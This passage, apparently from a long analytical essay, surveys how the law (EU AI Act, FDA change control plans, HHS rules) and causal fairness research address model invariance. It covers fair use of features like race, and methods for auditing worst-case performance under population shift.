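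The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were missing. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### Model changes that the FDA approves in advance

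American regulation of medical software gives a public agency more say over what the developer declares. A manufacturer normally has to return to the FDA before making a significant change to an approved device. Since retraining a model can be such a change, the agency lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

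1. A list of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model and testing it, with pass marks set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. If a changed model misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record it and keep the change out of the device. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

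In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software helps primary care providers assess skin lesions, and its manufacturer has validated it with one camera. The plan permits other phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, if the software performs as well with them as it did originally. The manufacturer can then add two new smartphones without a new application, but it needs one to use a heat-sensing camera or to offer the software directly to patients.

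Such a plan covers most of what an invariance requirement has to specify. It lets the camera vary as long as it meets a minimum specification, and it requires performance to stay within a stated tolerance. In another example, software warns staff when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original version catches 90% of crises and the plan allows a margin of two percentage points. The retrained version must have significantly fewer false alarms, and its test results must rule out a fall below 88%. The manufacturer proposes the margin, but the FDA can reject it.

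A plan can also let the manufacturer adapt a model to a particular hospital, if the plan explains which local conditions justify doing so. This is useful where the right prediction varies between hospitals, as with the diagnostic criteria in the earlier pneumonia example.

However, the plans mainly cover changes to the software, and a hospital's patients can change while the software stays the same. The guidance addresses changes in patients less directly. It recommends that manufacturers test on data from several sites that did not supply training data and explain how they will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients. It also suggests data drift as a possible trigger for retraining.

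The FDA (2025) issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance covers all the main routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but a statute gives the agency the power to authorize plans.

### Decision tools in American hospitals

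The health department, HHS, regulates those who use such tools as well as those who sell them. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools" (the provision is reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). DLA Piper (2024) explains that these providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that take race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the definition is broad, covering tools that recommend care or determine eligibility but not those for scheduling or staffing.

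The duty to search for tools would have covered the 2009 kidney equation because of its race term, and it also covers the 2021 equation, which uses age and sex. It would not cover a model that uses a patient's postcode as a proxy for race, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to that model.

The rule leaves hospitals to decide what to do about the tools they find and, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, does not specify how to identify or reduce the risks. One factor in judging a hospital's efforts, according to the National Law Review, is whether it has a process for evaluating tools, which may include asking the developer or reading medical journals. A hospital could conclude that age and sex belong in the kidney equation, write down why, and keep using it.

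Hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025. Before that date, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities and a reorganization at HHS had made future enforcement less clear. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The ruling left the decision-tool provision in place, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) confirmed in June 2026 that the rest of the rule remained in force. HHS also promised that month to continue enforcing the protections on race, age and disability.

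### The retreat from disparate impact

Other recent American policy moves in the opposite direction. Under disparate-impact liability, an organization can break the law by using a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if the harm is unintentional. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible. That December, the Justice Department (2025) removed it from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers programs with federal funding. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was doing the same.

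Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing visits to patients for whom a model predicts high costs, and that from two racial groups of 100 equally ill patients each, the model selects 60 from the first and 40 from the second. The second group lives farther from clinics, so its past bills are lower. The model has no information about race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not change the prediction. A disparate-impact rule could still require the hospital to justify selecting patients by predicted cost. A rule against intentional discrimination would not, unless there was evidence that the hospital chose this criterion because it would disadvantage the second group.

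The new policy therefore favours requirements on how a decision treats race over requirements on its results. The race-free kidney equation fits this policy well. HHS argues that the old regulations encouraged institutions to balance their numbers by race to avoid investigation. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Critics reply that intent is hard to prove, especially for a model that nobody designed to disadvantage anyone.

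LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of services for older people, notes that HHS issued its rule without first inviting public comment. It also explains that patients with disparate-impact claims now effectively have no remedy under Title VI, because the agencies no longer enforce disparate impact and the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue over it. Other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognize disparate impact.

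The July rule changed only the Title VI regulations, so hospitals must still look for decision tools that use race. Its effect on the meaning of "discrimination" under Section 1557 is less certain. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, considers disparate impact a core feature of that law's design, but the department that enforces the law now rejects the concept under Title VI. A hospital has less reason than before to worry about a tool that disadvantages a racial group without using race. A later administration could reverse the policy, as it could the purchasing rules for language models.

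### Is law too slow and too vague?

These cases support the complaint that law moves slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until the end of 2027. Even the kidney reform, which critics called rushed, took two years from the task force's first meeting to the ban on race-based formulas. Raposo (2026) makes a different complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements without fixing this.

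The law also uses vague terms, such as "appropriate" robustness and "reasonable efforts". More precise terms would often be worse, because no legislature could list every shift that matters for loan scores, skin cameras and kidney tests, and any list would soon be out of date.

A law can require a company to declare which changes its model withstands, how large they may be, what stays the same and how much error is acceptable, without dictating the answers. It can then penalize the company if the declaration is false. The people who know the system write the details, and the duty to write them doesn't become obsolete when the technology changes. The FDA's plans come closest to this, because they contain specific limits that the manufacturer must keep to.

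How well this works depends on who reviews the declaration. A company can promise very little or choose a tolerance that suits it. An FDA reviewer can reject such a plan before the product goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers of most of the listed systems assess their own compliance, so a weak declaration may go unchallenged until a regulator investigates or something goes wrong.

A declaration is also not enough when people disagree about what is acceptable. The race term in the 2009 kidney equation was already public, so requiring its disclosure would have changed nothing. Someone with authority had to decide whether hospitals could keep using it.

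## Is there a fact about which features are legitimate?

The American transplant network settled the use of race in its kidney formulas by issuing a rule. If there is a fact about which features a formula may use, such a rule can be right or wrong, and whoever is best at finding the answer should decide. If there is no such fact, the decision is a choice between people's interests. Machine-learning researchers often write as if there is such a fact, because they call the features they want a model to ignore "spurious", which suggests that these features are somehow false.

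### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other, for example because chance or a common cause produced it. Few machine-learning researchers use the word this way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) classifies 287 papers by the reasons given for objecting to a correlation.

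In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model learned to use a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. The marker's position differed slightly between hospitals, so it indicated which hospital the X-ray came from, and therefore how common pneumonia was there.

| Reason for objecting | Share of papers | What is wrong with the X-ray model |
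|---|---|---|
| The correlation will not generalize | 44% | It may fail on pictures from another hospital |
| The feature is irrelevant to the task | 36% | The marker is not part of the lungs |
| Using the feature does harm | 28% | Patients may get the wrong diagnosis |
| A human would not use the feature | 18% | A doctor would look at the lungs |
| The relation is not causal | 4% | Moving the marker would not make anyone ill |

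The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang developed the categories on 65 papers and then applied them to the rest, which may have made other reasons harder to notice. Even so, the share for causation is strikingly low.

All five objections apply to the marker, but which one a researcher has in mind affects how to fix the model and whether to keep it. For example, if the model will only ever run at the original three hospitals, and nothing there changes, the objection about generalization no longer applies, but the other four still do.

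The comparison with a doctor is also complicated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of X-rays at one hospital show pneumonia and 2% at another. If an X-ray gives no evidence either way, the right estimate is the hospital's own rate, and a good doctor would use it. But if the model has already used that rate, and the doctor adjusts for it again because they expect the model to report only what the lungs look like, the rate counts twice. At the second hospital, a model that always answers "no pneumonia" is right 98% of the time but misses every sick patient, so someone worried about harm would reject it.

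Each reason also depends on something a person must specify. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who want a correlation to generalize rarely specify to which populations. The goal of making a model see as humans do is ambiguous because visual perception differs between cultures, and many developers want models to outperform humans anyway. Relevance depends on the task. ImageNet, a widely used image collection, includes a picture of a person proudly holding up a fish, labeled "tench", the species. Only the fish is relevant to that label, but the person would probably describe the picture differently.

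### Purpose and causal structure

Bell and Wang conclude that a correlation is spurious only relative to what someone wants from a model. They start from underspecification, the fact that many functions fit the same training data, so training may not return the one the developer wanted. When the result disappoints, the developer calls the correlation behind it spurious, though the same data could have served a developer with different goals.

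A causal realist, who holds that causal structure does not depend on what anyone wants, can reply that this confuses a word with the thing it describes. Even if people used "poisonous" loosely, there would still be a fact about which mushrooms kill. Similarly, the marker does not cause pneumonia, and changing the purpose would not change that.

Statham (2018), in *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement*, challenges this separation of facts from values. Using the debate over alternative energy, Statham argues that people's values also affect how they model causes. For instance, people have to choose which variables to include, and someone who cares about landscapes may include effects of wind farms that others leave out. This is a good reason to ask who drew a causal graph. The arrows are still not a matter of taste, because once people agree on the variables and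 how to measure them, experiments can often show whether changing one variable changes another.

The harder question for the realist is whether causal facts determine what a model may use, and Bell and Wang's example of tides and moonlight suggests that they do not. The phase of the moon affects both how bright the night is and how far apart high and low tide are, but brightness has no effect on the sea. The correlation is therefore spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and a model could use it to predict tides. Because tides are largest around both the full moon and the new moon, a model would learn to expect large tides on very bright and very dark nights.

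Causal knowledge shows where this model will fail. A cloudy night at half-moon is as dark as a clear night at new moon, so the model will predict a large tide when the real one is small. The model is also useless for changing the tide, because floodlights would change the brightness of the night without affecting the water. But a sailor without a tide table could sensibly rely on it on clear nights. The sailor can use the causal graph to see what happens under each change, but must still decide which changes matter.

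Most nurses are women, and an image generator that has learned this may draw a woman whenever someone asks for a nurse. The correlation is stable and may well be causal, since upbringing, expectations and hiring all affect who becomes a nurse. It would then not be spurious by the statistical definition, but many people object to the pictures because they reinforce a stereotype.

Suppose that 90% of nurses are women. An image generator could draw nurses as women 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. Anyone who wants the pictures to reflect the profession has reason to reject 100%, because it leaves out every male nurse. The choice between 90% and 50% depends on whether the pictures should show the world as it is or as it could be, and the facts don't settle that. A hospital estimating how many of its nurses will take maternity leave has a different purpose, and could use the same correlation without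 reinforcing anything.

Causal structure is a fact, but a feature's legitimacy also depends on a purpose and on a judgement about harm, so a non-causal correlation can be acceptable and a causal one objectionable.

### Counterfactual fairness

People disagree most about features that predict well, may be real causes and are connected with race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a general rule for these cases, the same idea that Veitch and colleagues later applied to text. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

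P(prediction if A = a | what we know about the person) = P(prediction if A = a′ | what we know about the person)

Here A is a protected attribute, a is the person's actual group and a′ is another. Checking the rule requires a causal model and takes three steps:

1. Use the person's data to estimate the background characteristics that A does not affect.
2. Change A in the causal model and keep those characteristics fixed.
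3. Recalculate everything that A does affect, including the prediction.

Their example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 for members of this group. If two drivers both have an aggressiveness of 3, the one in the group has a liking for red of 5 and the one outside it has 3. An insurer that ignores race and sets prices by car colour will charge the driver in the group more. An insurer that knows each driver's race can subtract the 2 and charge both the same.

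Leaving a protected attribute out of a model is therefore different from making the model invariant to it, and sometimes the model needs the attribute to become invariant. A ban on using race as an input, like the transplant network's, would rule out this correction.

Kusner and colleagues tested the rule on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex affected all three, so their fair models used estimates of what remained after removing those effects. The table gives the typical size of the prediction error.

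| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Fair, assuming that race and sex shift each score by a fixed amount | 0.918 |
| Fair, assuming a hidden trait called "knowledge" | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of the model that used every feature. Whether this makes the fair models worse is open to dispute. If the first-year grades are biased, as the researchers believed, the full model was more accurate partly because it predicted that bias.

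The rule also depends on counterfactual claims, which even experiments cannot always verify. Kusner and colleagues treat the untestable part of a causal model as conjecture, to be revised when new measurements contradict it.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness removes every influence of the protected attribute, which is often more than people want. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of women. The gap arose because more women applied to departments that turned away most applicants, and it vanished within departments. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) consider the effect of sex through choice of department fair, so they require a decision to stay the same only when sex changes along the unfair paths. An admissible path is one along which the attribute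 may affect the decision.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a college-admissions example that shows what the choice of paths involves. Race affects a student's educational opportunities, which affect the admissions test score in two ways:

race → opportunities → preparation → test score → admission 
race → opportunities → test score → admission

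The first path runs through the student's preparation. The second represents influences such as access to test coaching, which can raise a score without improving that preparation. A college might permit only the first path.

Suppose a student scores 600, and fewer opportunities lowered that score by 50 points through weaker preparation and by 30 through lack of coaching. If the college permits both paths, it uses 600. If it forbids only the coaching path, it uses 630. If it forbids both, as counterfactual fairness requires, it uses 680. All three numbers follow from the same graph and data.

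The example also shows why a list of legitimate features would not be enough. The test score carries both the permitted influence and the forbidden one, so neither keeping it nor dropping it is right. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes a similar case, in which the protected attribute is allowed to affect a feature through one intermediate variable but not directly. Chiappa and Gillam's method corrects such features. It estimates how far a person differs from what the causal model predicts, removes the forbidden part of the attribute's effect and keeps the rest. Some earlier methods averaged over the affected features, which discarded the information they contained about the individual.

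Drawing a path-specific graph requires both sociological claims about what causes what and normative judgements about which effects are fair, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out. A statistician may be well placed to make the causal claims, but has no special authority to judge which effects are fair.

Nilforoshan and colleagues worry instead that these rules lead to bad results even when the graph is right. They prove that a policy satisfying any of the common causal definitions of fairness is almost always worse than some policy that violates it, for everyone who values well-prepared students, a diverse class, or both, and dislikes neither. The college could have had more graduates and more diversity. Under one prominent definition, it would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

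This is a serious problem for anyone who adopts a causal rule to get better results. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks a college should not treat two applicants differently because of race, even if doing so would benefit everyone on average. That person cares about how the college decides as well as whom it admits, so the proof does not cover them.

### Can an analyst change only a person's race or sex?

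All these definitions compare a person with a version of that person who has a different race or sex. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that this comparison rests on a mistake about what race and sex are.

Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. In the Berkeley graph, an analyst can hold the choice of department fixed while changing the applicant's sex. This makes sense if sex is a trait that exists separately from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex, as a social category, is partly made up of those supposed effects.

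They explain this with religion. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so the relation is constitutive, like that between hydrogen and water, though someone might draw a causal arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass. If every Catholic began attending a synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now, and an analyst could not assume that the other effects of being Catholic would stay the same.

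Similarly, they say that mathematics is "a male-y thing", because more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. In a society where equal numbers of women and men applied to mathematics, being a woman would have a different meaning. How Berkeley would treat women in that society may reveal little about whether it discriminates in ours.

Their argument also explains why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people for having attached earlobes is unfair, but earlobes have no social significance, so the rejection does not add to a wider pattern of disadvantage. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would be discrimination in the fuller sense. On this view, an analyst who isolates the "direct effect" by removing the wider pattern also removes what made the act discriminatory.

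Defenders of causal methods have several replies. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for a collection of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Other researchers study only what a decision-maker perceives. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* questions the assumptions behind equating the effect of perceived race with discrimination.

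*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids assuming modularity by using "backtracking" counterfactuals. These keep the causal mechanisms fixed and describe how a person's background circumstances would have differed if the person had belonged to another group.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) argues that race may be partly made up of social facts and still be a cause. The paper compares race to colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, both "it was crimson" and "it was red" explain why it pecked at a crimson object. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, but that doesn't stop redness from being a cause. The two descriptions belong in separate models, with a rule that matches shades to colours. Likewise, one model can contain race and another the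 things that constitute it, such as appearance, ancestry and social position.

The matching rule has to specify what race consists of, and the verdict can depend on that definition. Suppose a lender rejects everyone from one neighbourhood and considers nothing else. If living there is part of what constitutes race in that city, changing an applicant's race can include changing the address, and the lender discriminates directly. If the address is merely correlated with race, an analyst will hold it fixed and find no direct discrimination. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires normative judgements. Its advantage is that analysts must write these judgements down, so others can challenge them.

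The objection threatens some causal claims about race more than others. The gap in callbacks is a fact about how employers responded to names, whatever race consists of. But an analyst has no such experiment to consult when calculating what a particular woman's application would have looked like if she had been a man. The result depends on which parts of her life the analyst counts as part of being a woman.

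### The hospital readmission simulation

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more optimistic about causal graphs. They argue that a graph lets engineers block only the unacceptable influences in a model, and that doing so can improve fairness, privacy and robustness together without reducing accuracy. They illustrate this with a model that predicts whether simulated patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

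Age is the protected attribute, and it affects readmission along three paths:

age → laboratory results → readmission (permitted) 
age → insurance type → readmission (forbidden) 
age → readmission (forbidden)

The data also come from three hospitals. Their policies affect readmission, so the model may use this influence. Each hospital's data also contain artifacts, for instance from its imaging equipment, that reveal the hospital but don't affect the patient.

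The researchers generated 6,000 patients and compared five methods.

| Method | Information used | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Age, laboratory results, insurance, artifacts | None |
| Privacy | The same | Random noise added to every feature |
| Fairness | Laboratory results, insurance, artifacts | Penalty if average predictions differ between age groups |
| Partly causal | Laboratory results, insurance, artifacts | Extra training on altered insurance types and additional simulated hospitals |
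| Fully causal | Laboratory results, hospital | Age, insurance and artifacts dropped |

The fully causal model scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The partly causal model did best at a hospital absent from the training data, probably because it was trained on data from more hospitals.

The fairness method penalizes any difference in average predictions between the age groups, including the part that comes through a permitted path. In the simulation, the difference in age raises the laboratory value by 0.8 on average, and each unit of that value adds 1.5 to the readmission score, so the permitted path accounts for a difference of 1.2 between the groups. The penalty pushes the model to suppress this medical information along with the effect of insurance. It also made the model rely more on the artifacts. The privacy method added noise to everything, which reduced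 accuracy, yet an attacker could still partly infer patients' insurance type from the laboratory results.

One simulated graph can show that such a case is possible, but not that it is common. Binkyte and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and list most of its limits. The fully causal model was given the true graph, which no hospital has. It scored perfectly on explainability by definition, because explainability was measured as the share of variation in predictions that came from features the researchers had approved. The fairness score measured how much predictions changed with insurance type, so a model without that feature could not fail. Privacy also meant hiding insurance type, so dropping that feature helped with both goals.

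The accuracy result is more surprising, because insurance type affects readmission in the simulation and dropping it discards useful information. The fully causal model may have had an advantage because only it was given each patient's hospital, while the other methods had to infer this from the artifacts. Giving every method the hospital's identity would show how much of the advantage came from the graph.

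The simulation also cannot test whether insurance type should be forbidden, because the researchers decided that before they started. Suppose two equal-sized groups of patients have the same laboratory results, but 20% of the group with good insurance return to hospital, compared with 35% of the group with poor insurance. A model that ignores insurance gives everyone a risk of 27.5%. If the hospital offers a nurse's visit to anyone above 30%, nobody gets one, including the patients with poor insurance, who needed it most. If an insurer uses the same model to set prices, ignoring insurance type protects those patients from a higher charge. The graph and the data are the same in both cases, but the path from insurance type to readmission looks useful for assigning nurse's visits and unfair for setting prices.

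### Conflicts between invariances

The simulation supports a broader argument by Binkyte and colleagues that the familiar conflicts between goals for AI systems are conflicts between invariances, because each goal requires a model to stay stable under a different change.

| Goal | What changes | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A person's protected attribute | Behave the same |
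| Robustness | The environment | Perform about as well |
| Privacy | One person's record in the training data | Behave almost the same |
| Explainability | Relevant or irrelevant details of a case | Respond to the first and ignore the second |
| Accuracy on the training distribution | Nothing | Use whatever predicts |

A graph can help locate conflicts between goals. For example, a model may gain accuracy on its training data by using insurance type, which it must ignore to be fair. The graph can also show when a conflict is avoidable. Engineers who protect privacy by adding noise to every feature needlessly damage the laboratory results, and a graph can show them which features to leave alone.

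The claim that causality resolves these conflicts is harder to accept. For robustness, Binkyte and colleagues rely on the stability of causal mechanisms, but restricting models to causal features did not improve accuracy in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks.

Some conflicts come from a lack of data, which no graph can supply. A clinic might hide whether any one patient is in its records by raising or lowering each count it publishes by about three cases. This would change the rate of a disease by about 0.03 percentage points in a group of 10,000 patients, but by about 15 points in a group of 20. Such noise makes the statistics least reliable for small minorities. Binkyte and colleagues recognize this problem and cite evidence that causal models need less noise for the same privacy protection, but they accept that stronger privacy often makes a model less useful.

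More importantly, they concede that some conflicts about fairness come from disagreements about values. People may agree that a causal relation exists and still think it wrong to use it in a decision. In these cases a graph shows where the disagreement lies but cannot end it. The conflict over the kidney equation was of this kind, between an estimate that ignores race and one that means the same for every group.

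### What evidence could settle

Some disputes that sound moral depend partly on facts. People who think it is fair for sex to affect admission through choice of department often assume that applicants chose freely. Researchers could test this by sending university advisers enquiries that differ only in the student's name and recording which departments they recommend. If advisers steered women away from mathematics, many people would probably stop calling the effect fair. If women's choices instead reflected expectations formed at school, everyone could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a university has a duty to compensate for those expectations.

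Evidence can also show what effects a rule would have. A hospital could offer free follow-up appointments to a random half of its poorly insured patients and see whether fewer of them return. The result would help the hospital decide whether to use insurance type when it allocates nurses' visits, but it would not show whether it is acceptable for an insurer to charge these patients more. Information about consequences can still change people's judgements, as it did in the survey about using race and gender in bail decisions.

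A third group of questions may have answers that nobody can find. Two causal models can make the same predictions about every observation and every possible experiment but different predictions about what grade a particular student would have received as a member of another race. Kusner and colleagues point to a method for making predictions approximately fair under several competing models at once. A law school could use it to avoid relying on a single model, but someone would still have to choose which models to include.

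## Checking a declared invariance across populations

Other people need a way to check that a model stays invariant to the shifts it is supposed to, no matter who chose those shifts. The developer therefore has to write down which differences between populations the claimed invariance covers and which result would disprove it.

### What a declaration must contain

A testable declaration has to name what stays fixed during the shift and where the data come from, in addition to the decisions that Freiesleben and Grote list (what may vary, over what range, what must stay stable and with how much tolerance). The table gives a declaration for an invented model that warns emergency doctors when a patient may have sepsis. One of the model's features is a blood test for lactate, which doctors order for only some patients.

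| Part | Declaration |
|---|---|
| What may shift | How likely doctors are to order the test for a patient of a given age, with or without sepsis |
| What stays fixed | Patients' ages, how common sepsis is at each age, and how the other features depend on age, sepsis and the test order |
| Size of the shift | Any group that contains at least half of the patients and has the same mix of ages and sepsis as the whole |
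| Measures | The share of patients the model misclassifies, and the share of septic patients it misses |
| Tolerance | At most 6% misclassified and at most 40% missed, with 95% confidence |
| Data | 10,000 visits to Hospital A in 2025, none of which the developer used for training |

Under the size limit, no kind of patient can become more than twice as common as it is in the data. Someone other than the developer could also supply the data, as when stakeholders supply stress tests.

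The declaration has to list what stays fixed because a change in doctors' habits is easy to confuse with a change in patients. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, looked for the patients on whom a real diagnostic model did worst. When they let all the features shift, this group's ages differed substantially from the full sample's, but when they let only test orders shift, the ages stayed the same.

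Two measures are necessary because only about 2% of patients have sepsis, so a model that never gives a warning would meet the 6% ceiling while missing every case.

### Finding the patients on whom the model does worst

The simplest check changes the mix of known groups. Suppose a model errs on 8% of patients over 65 and 3% of younger ones, and 20% of patients are over 65. Its overall error is 4%, but it would be 5.5% if half the patients were over 65. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) uses this kind of reweighting to test fixed models on income and recidivism data, including on populations that contain only one group.

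An auditor who names the groups in advance can miss combinations of them on which the model performs poorly. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone.

The method of Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria searches for the worst group instead. It works as follows:

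1. The auditor names the variables that may shift, W, and those whose distribution must stay fixed, Z, and chooses a share s of the population. In the declaration, W is the test order, Z is age and sepsis, and s is one half.
2. A second model learns to predict the first model's average error for each combination of W and Z. Call this prediction μ(W, Z).
3. For each value of Z, the method finds a cutoff that a share s of the patients exceed.
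4. It selects the patients above the cutoff from data that it did not use in step 2. It then estimates the first model's error on them, using their actual outcomes to correct for mistakes in μ.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with other splits of the data, averages the results and calculates a confidence interval.

In symbols, the method estimates:

worst-case error = max over h of E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)] / s, 
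such that E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s for every value of Z

Here h(W, Z) is the fraction of patients with given values of W and Z who go into the group. The condition requires the group to include the same fraction of patients at every value of Z, which keeps the distribution of Z fixed.

A small example shows the calculation. Suppose all 10,000 patients in the declaration are the same age and 200 of them have sepsis.

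| Patients | Number | Misclassified | Number in the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, tested | 160 | 20% | 60 |
| Sepsis, not tested | 40 | 60% | 40 |
| No sepsis, tested | 1,000 | 15% | 1,000 |
| No sepsis, not tested | 8,800 | 2% | 3,900 |

The worst half must contain 100 of the 200 septic patients and 4,900 of the 9,800 others. Within each of these two groups, the method selects the patients with the highest error rate first. The model misclassifies 264 of the 5,000 patients selected, or 5.3%, compared with 3.8% of all patients. It misses 36% of the selected septic patients, compared with 28% of all septic patients.

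The margin of error on the 5.3% is about half a percentage point, so the model meets the first ceiling. Few patients had sepsis, so the margin on the 36% is about eight points, which is too wide for the auditor to confirm that the model meets the second ceiling of 40%. The auditor would need about 50,000 visits to do so if the estimate stayed at 36%.

The selected patients also show that problems would arise at a hospital where doctors tested 20% of patients without sepsis instead of 10%, and 60% of those with it instead of 80%. If the declaration had also let the frequency of sepsis shift, the worst half would have contained all 200 septic patients, and the error would have been 5.6%. But that is the error at a hospital where sepsis is twice as common, a shift the declaration doesn't cover.

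### How well the method worked on real patients

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a sepsis model, using data from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, doctors ordered it for 23%. The worst group in the first hospital's data also had a testing rate of 23% when it contained 39% of the patients. The model's estimated accuracy on this group roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

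This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of hospitals. The theory predicts only that accuracy at the second hospital should be no lower than the estimate, so the close match may be partly luck.

The model did worse where doctors tested widely instead of selectively, and the researchers suggest this finding could go into a warning label. They also compared the model with one trained by the graph surgery estimator to withstand changes in test orders. The second model performed better under such changes, but the difference was statistically significant only when the worst group was 10% of patients or less. A hospital whose test ordering differs only moderately from that in the data would therefore gain little from using the second model.

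The FDA funded this work, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the method, though the OECD does not vet or endorse what it lists. Li and colleagues argue that the method's statistical correction must also account for errors in the cutoff from step 3, and that the published proof is wrong. The practical risk seems small, because the true cutoff minimizes the formula it appears in, so a slightly wrong cutoff barely changes the result. An auditor whose verdict depends on the exact confidence interval could still check the method on simulated data with a known answer.

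The share s is harder to choose by calculation. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on a group the auditor wants to protect. To protect warfarin patients of every race aged 50 or over, for example, they set the share at 5%, the size of the smallest such group. The guarantee also covers every other group of that size, including ones nobody thought to name. But small shares require a lot of data and describe shifts that may be much larger than any the model will encounter in use.

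### How large a shift would make the model fail

An auditor can avoid choosing a size by fixing the tolerance and calculating how large a shift would exceed it. Li and colleagues calculate the smallest share of the population at which the worst-case error is still acceptable. For the invented sepsis model and the 6% ceiling, that share is about 40%. A lower share would be better, because the model would also work for smaller groups.

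Other measures of this kind express the size of a shift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL(new, old) = average, over the new distribution, of log(new probability / old probability)

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how easily a change in the population could overturn a statistical finding. Their s-value is the largest value of exp(−KL) among the shifts that reduce the quantity of interest to zero. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 means a small shift is enough to overturn the finding.

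Suppose a hospital group finds that a new model detects an average of three more sepsis cases a month per hospital than the old one. If this gain varies across hospitals according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the s-value is exp(−3²/2σ²). With σ = 2 it is 0.32, and with σ = 6 it is 0.88. The average gain is the same in both cases, but in the second a modest change in the mix of hospitals could eliminate it.

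Ordinary significance tests measure the uncertainty from sampling one population, not whether a result holds in others. Gupta and Rothenhäusler show the difference with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with almost the same regression line. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value 0.00217 in each, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, apply the idea to the cost of running a system. They define its stability as the smallest KL divergence that pushes the average cost up to a chosen threshold y:

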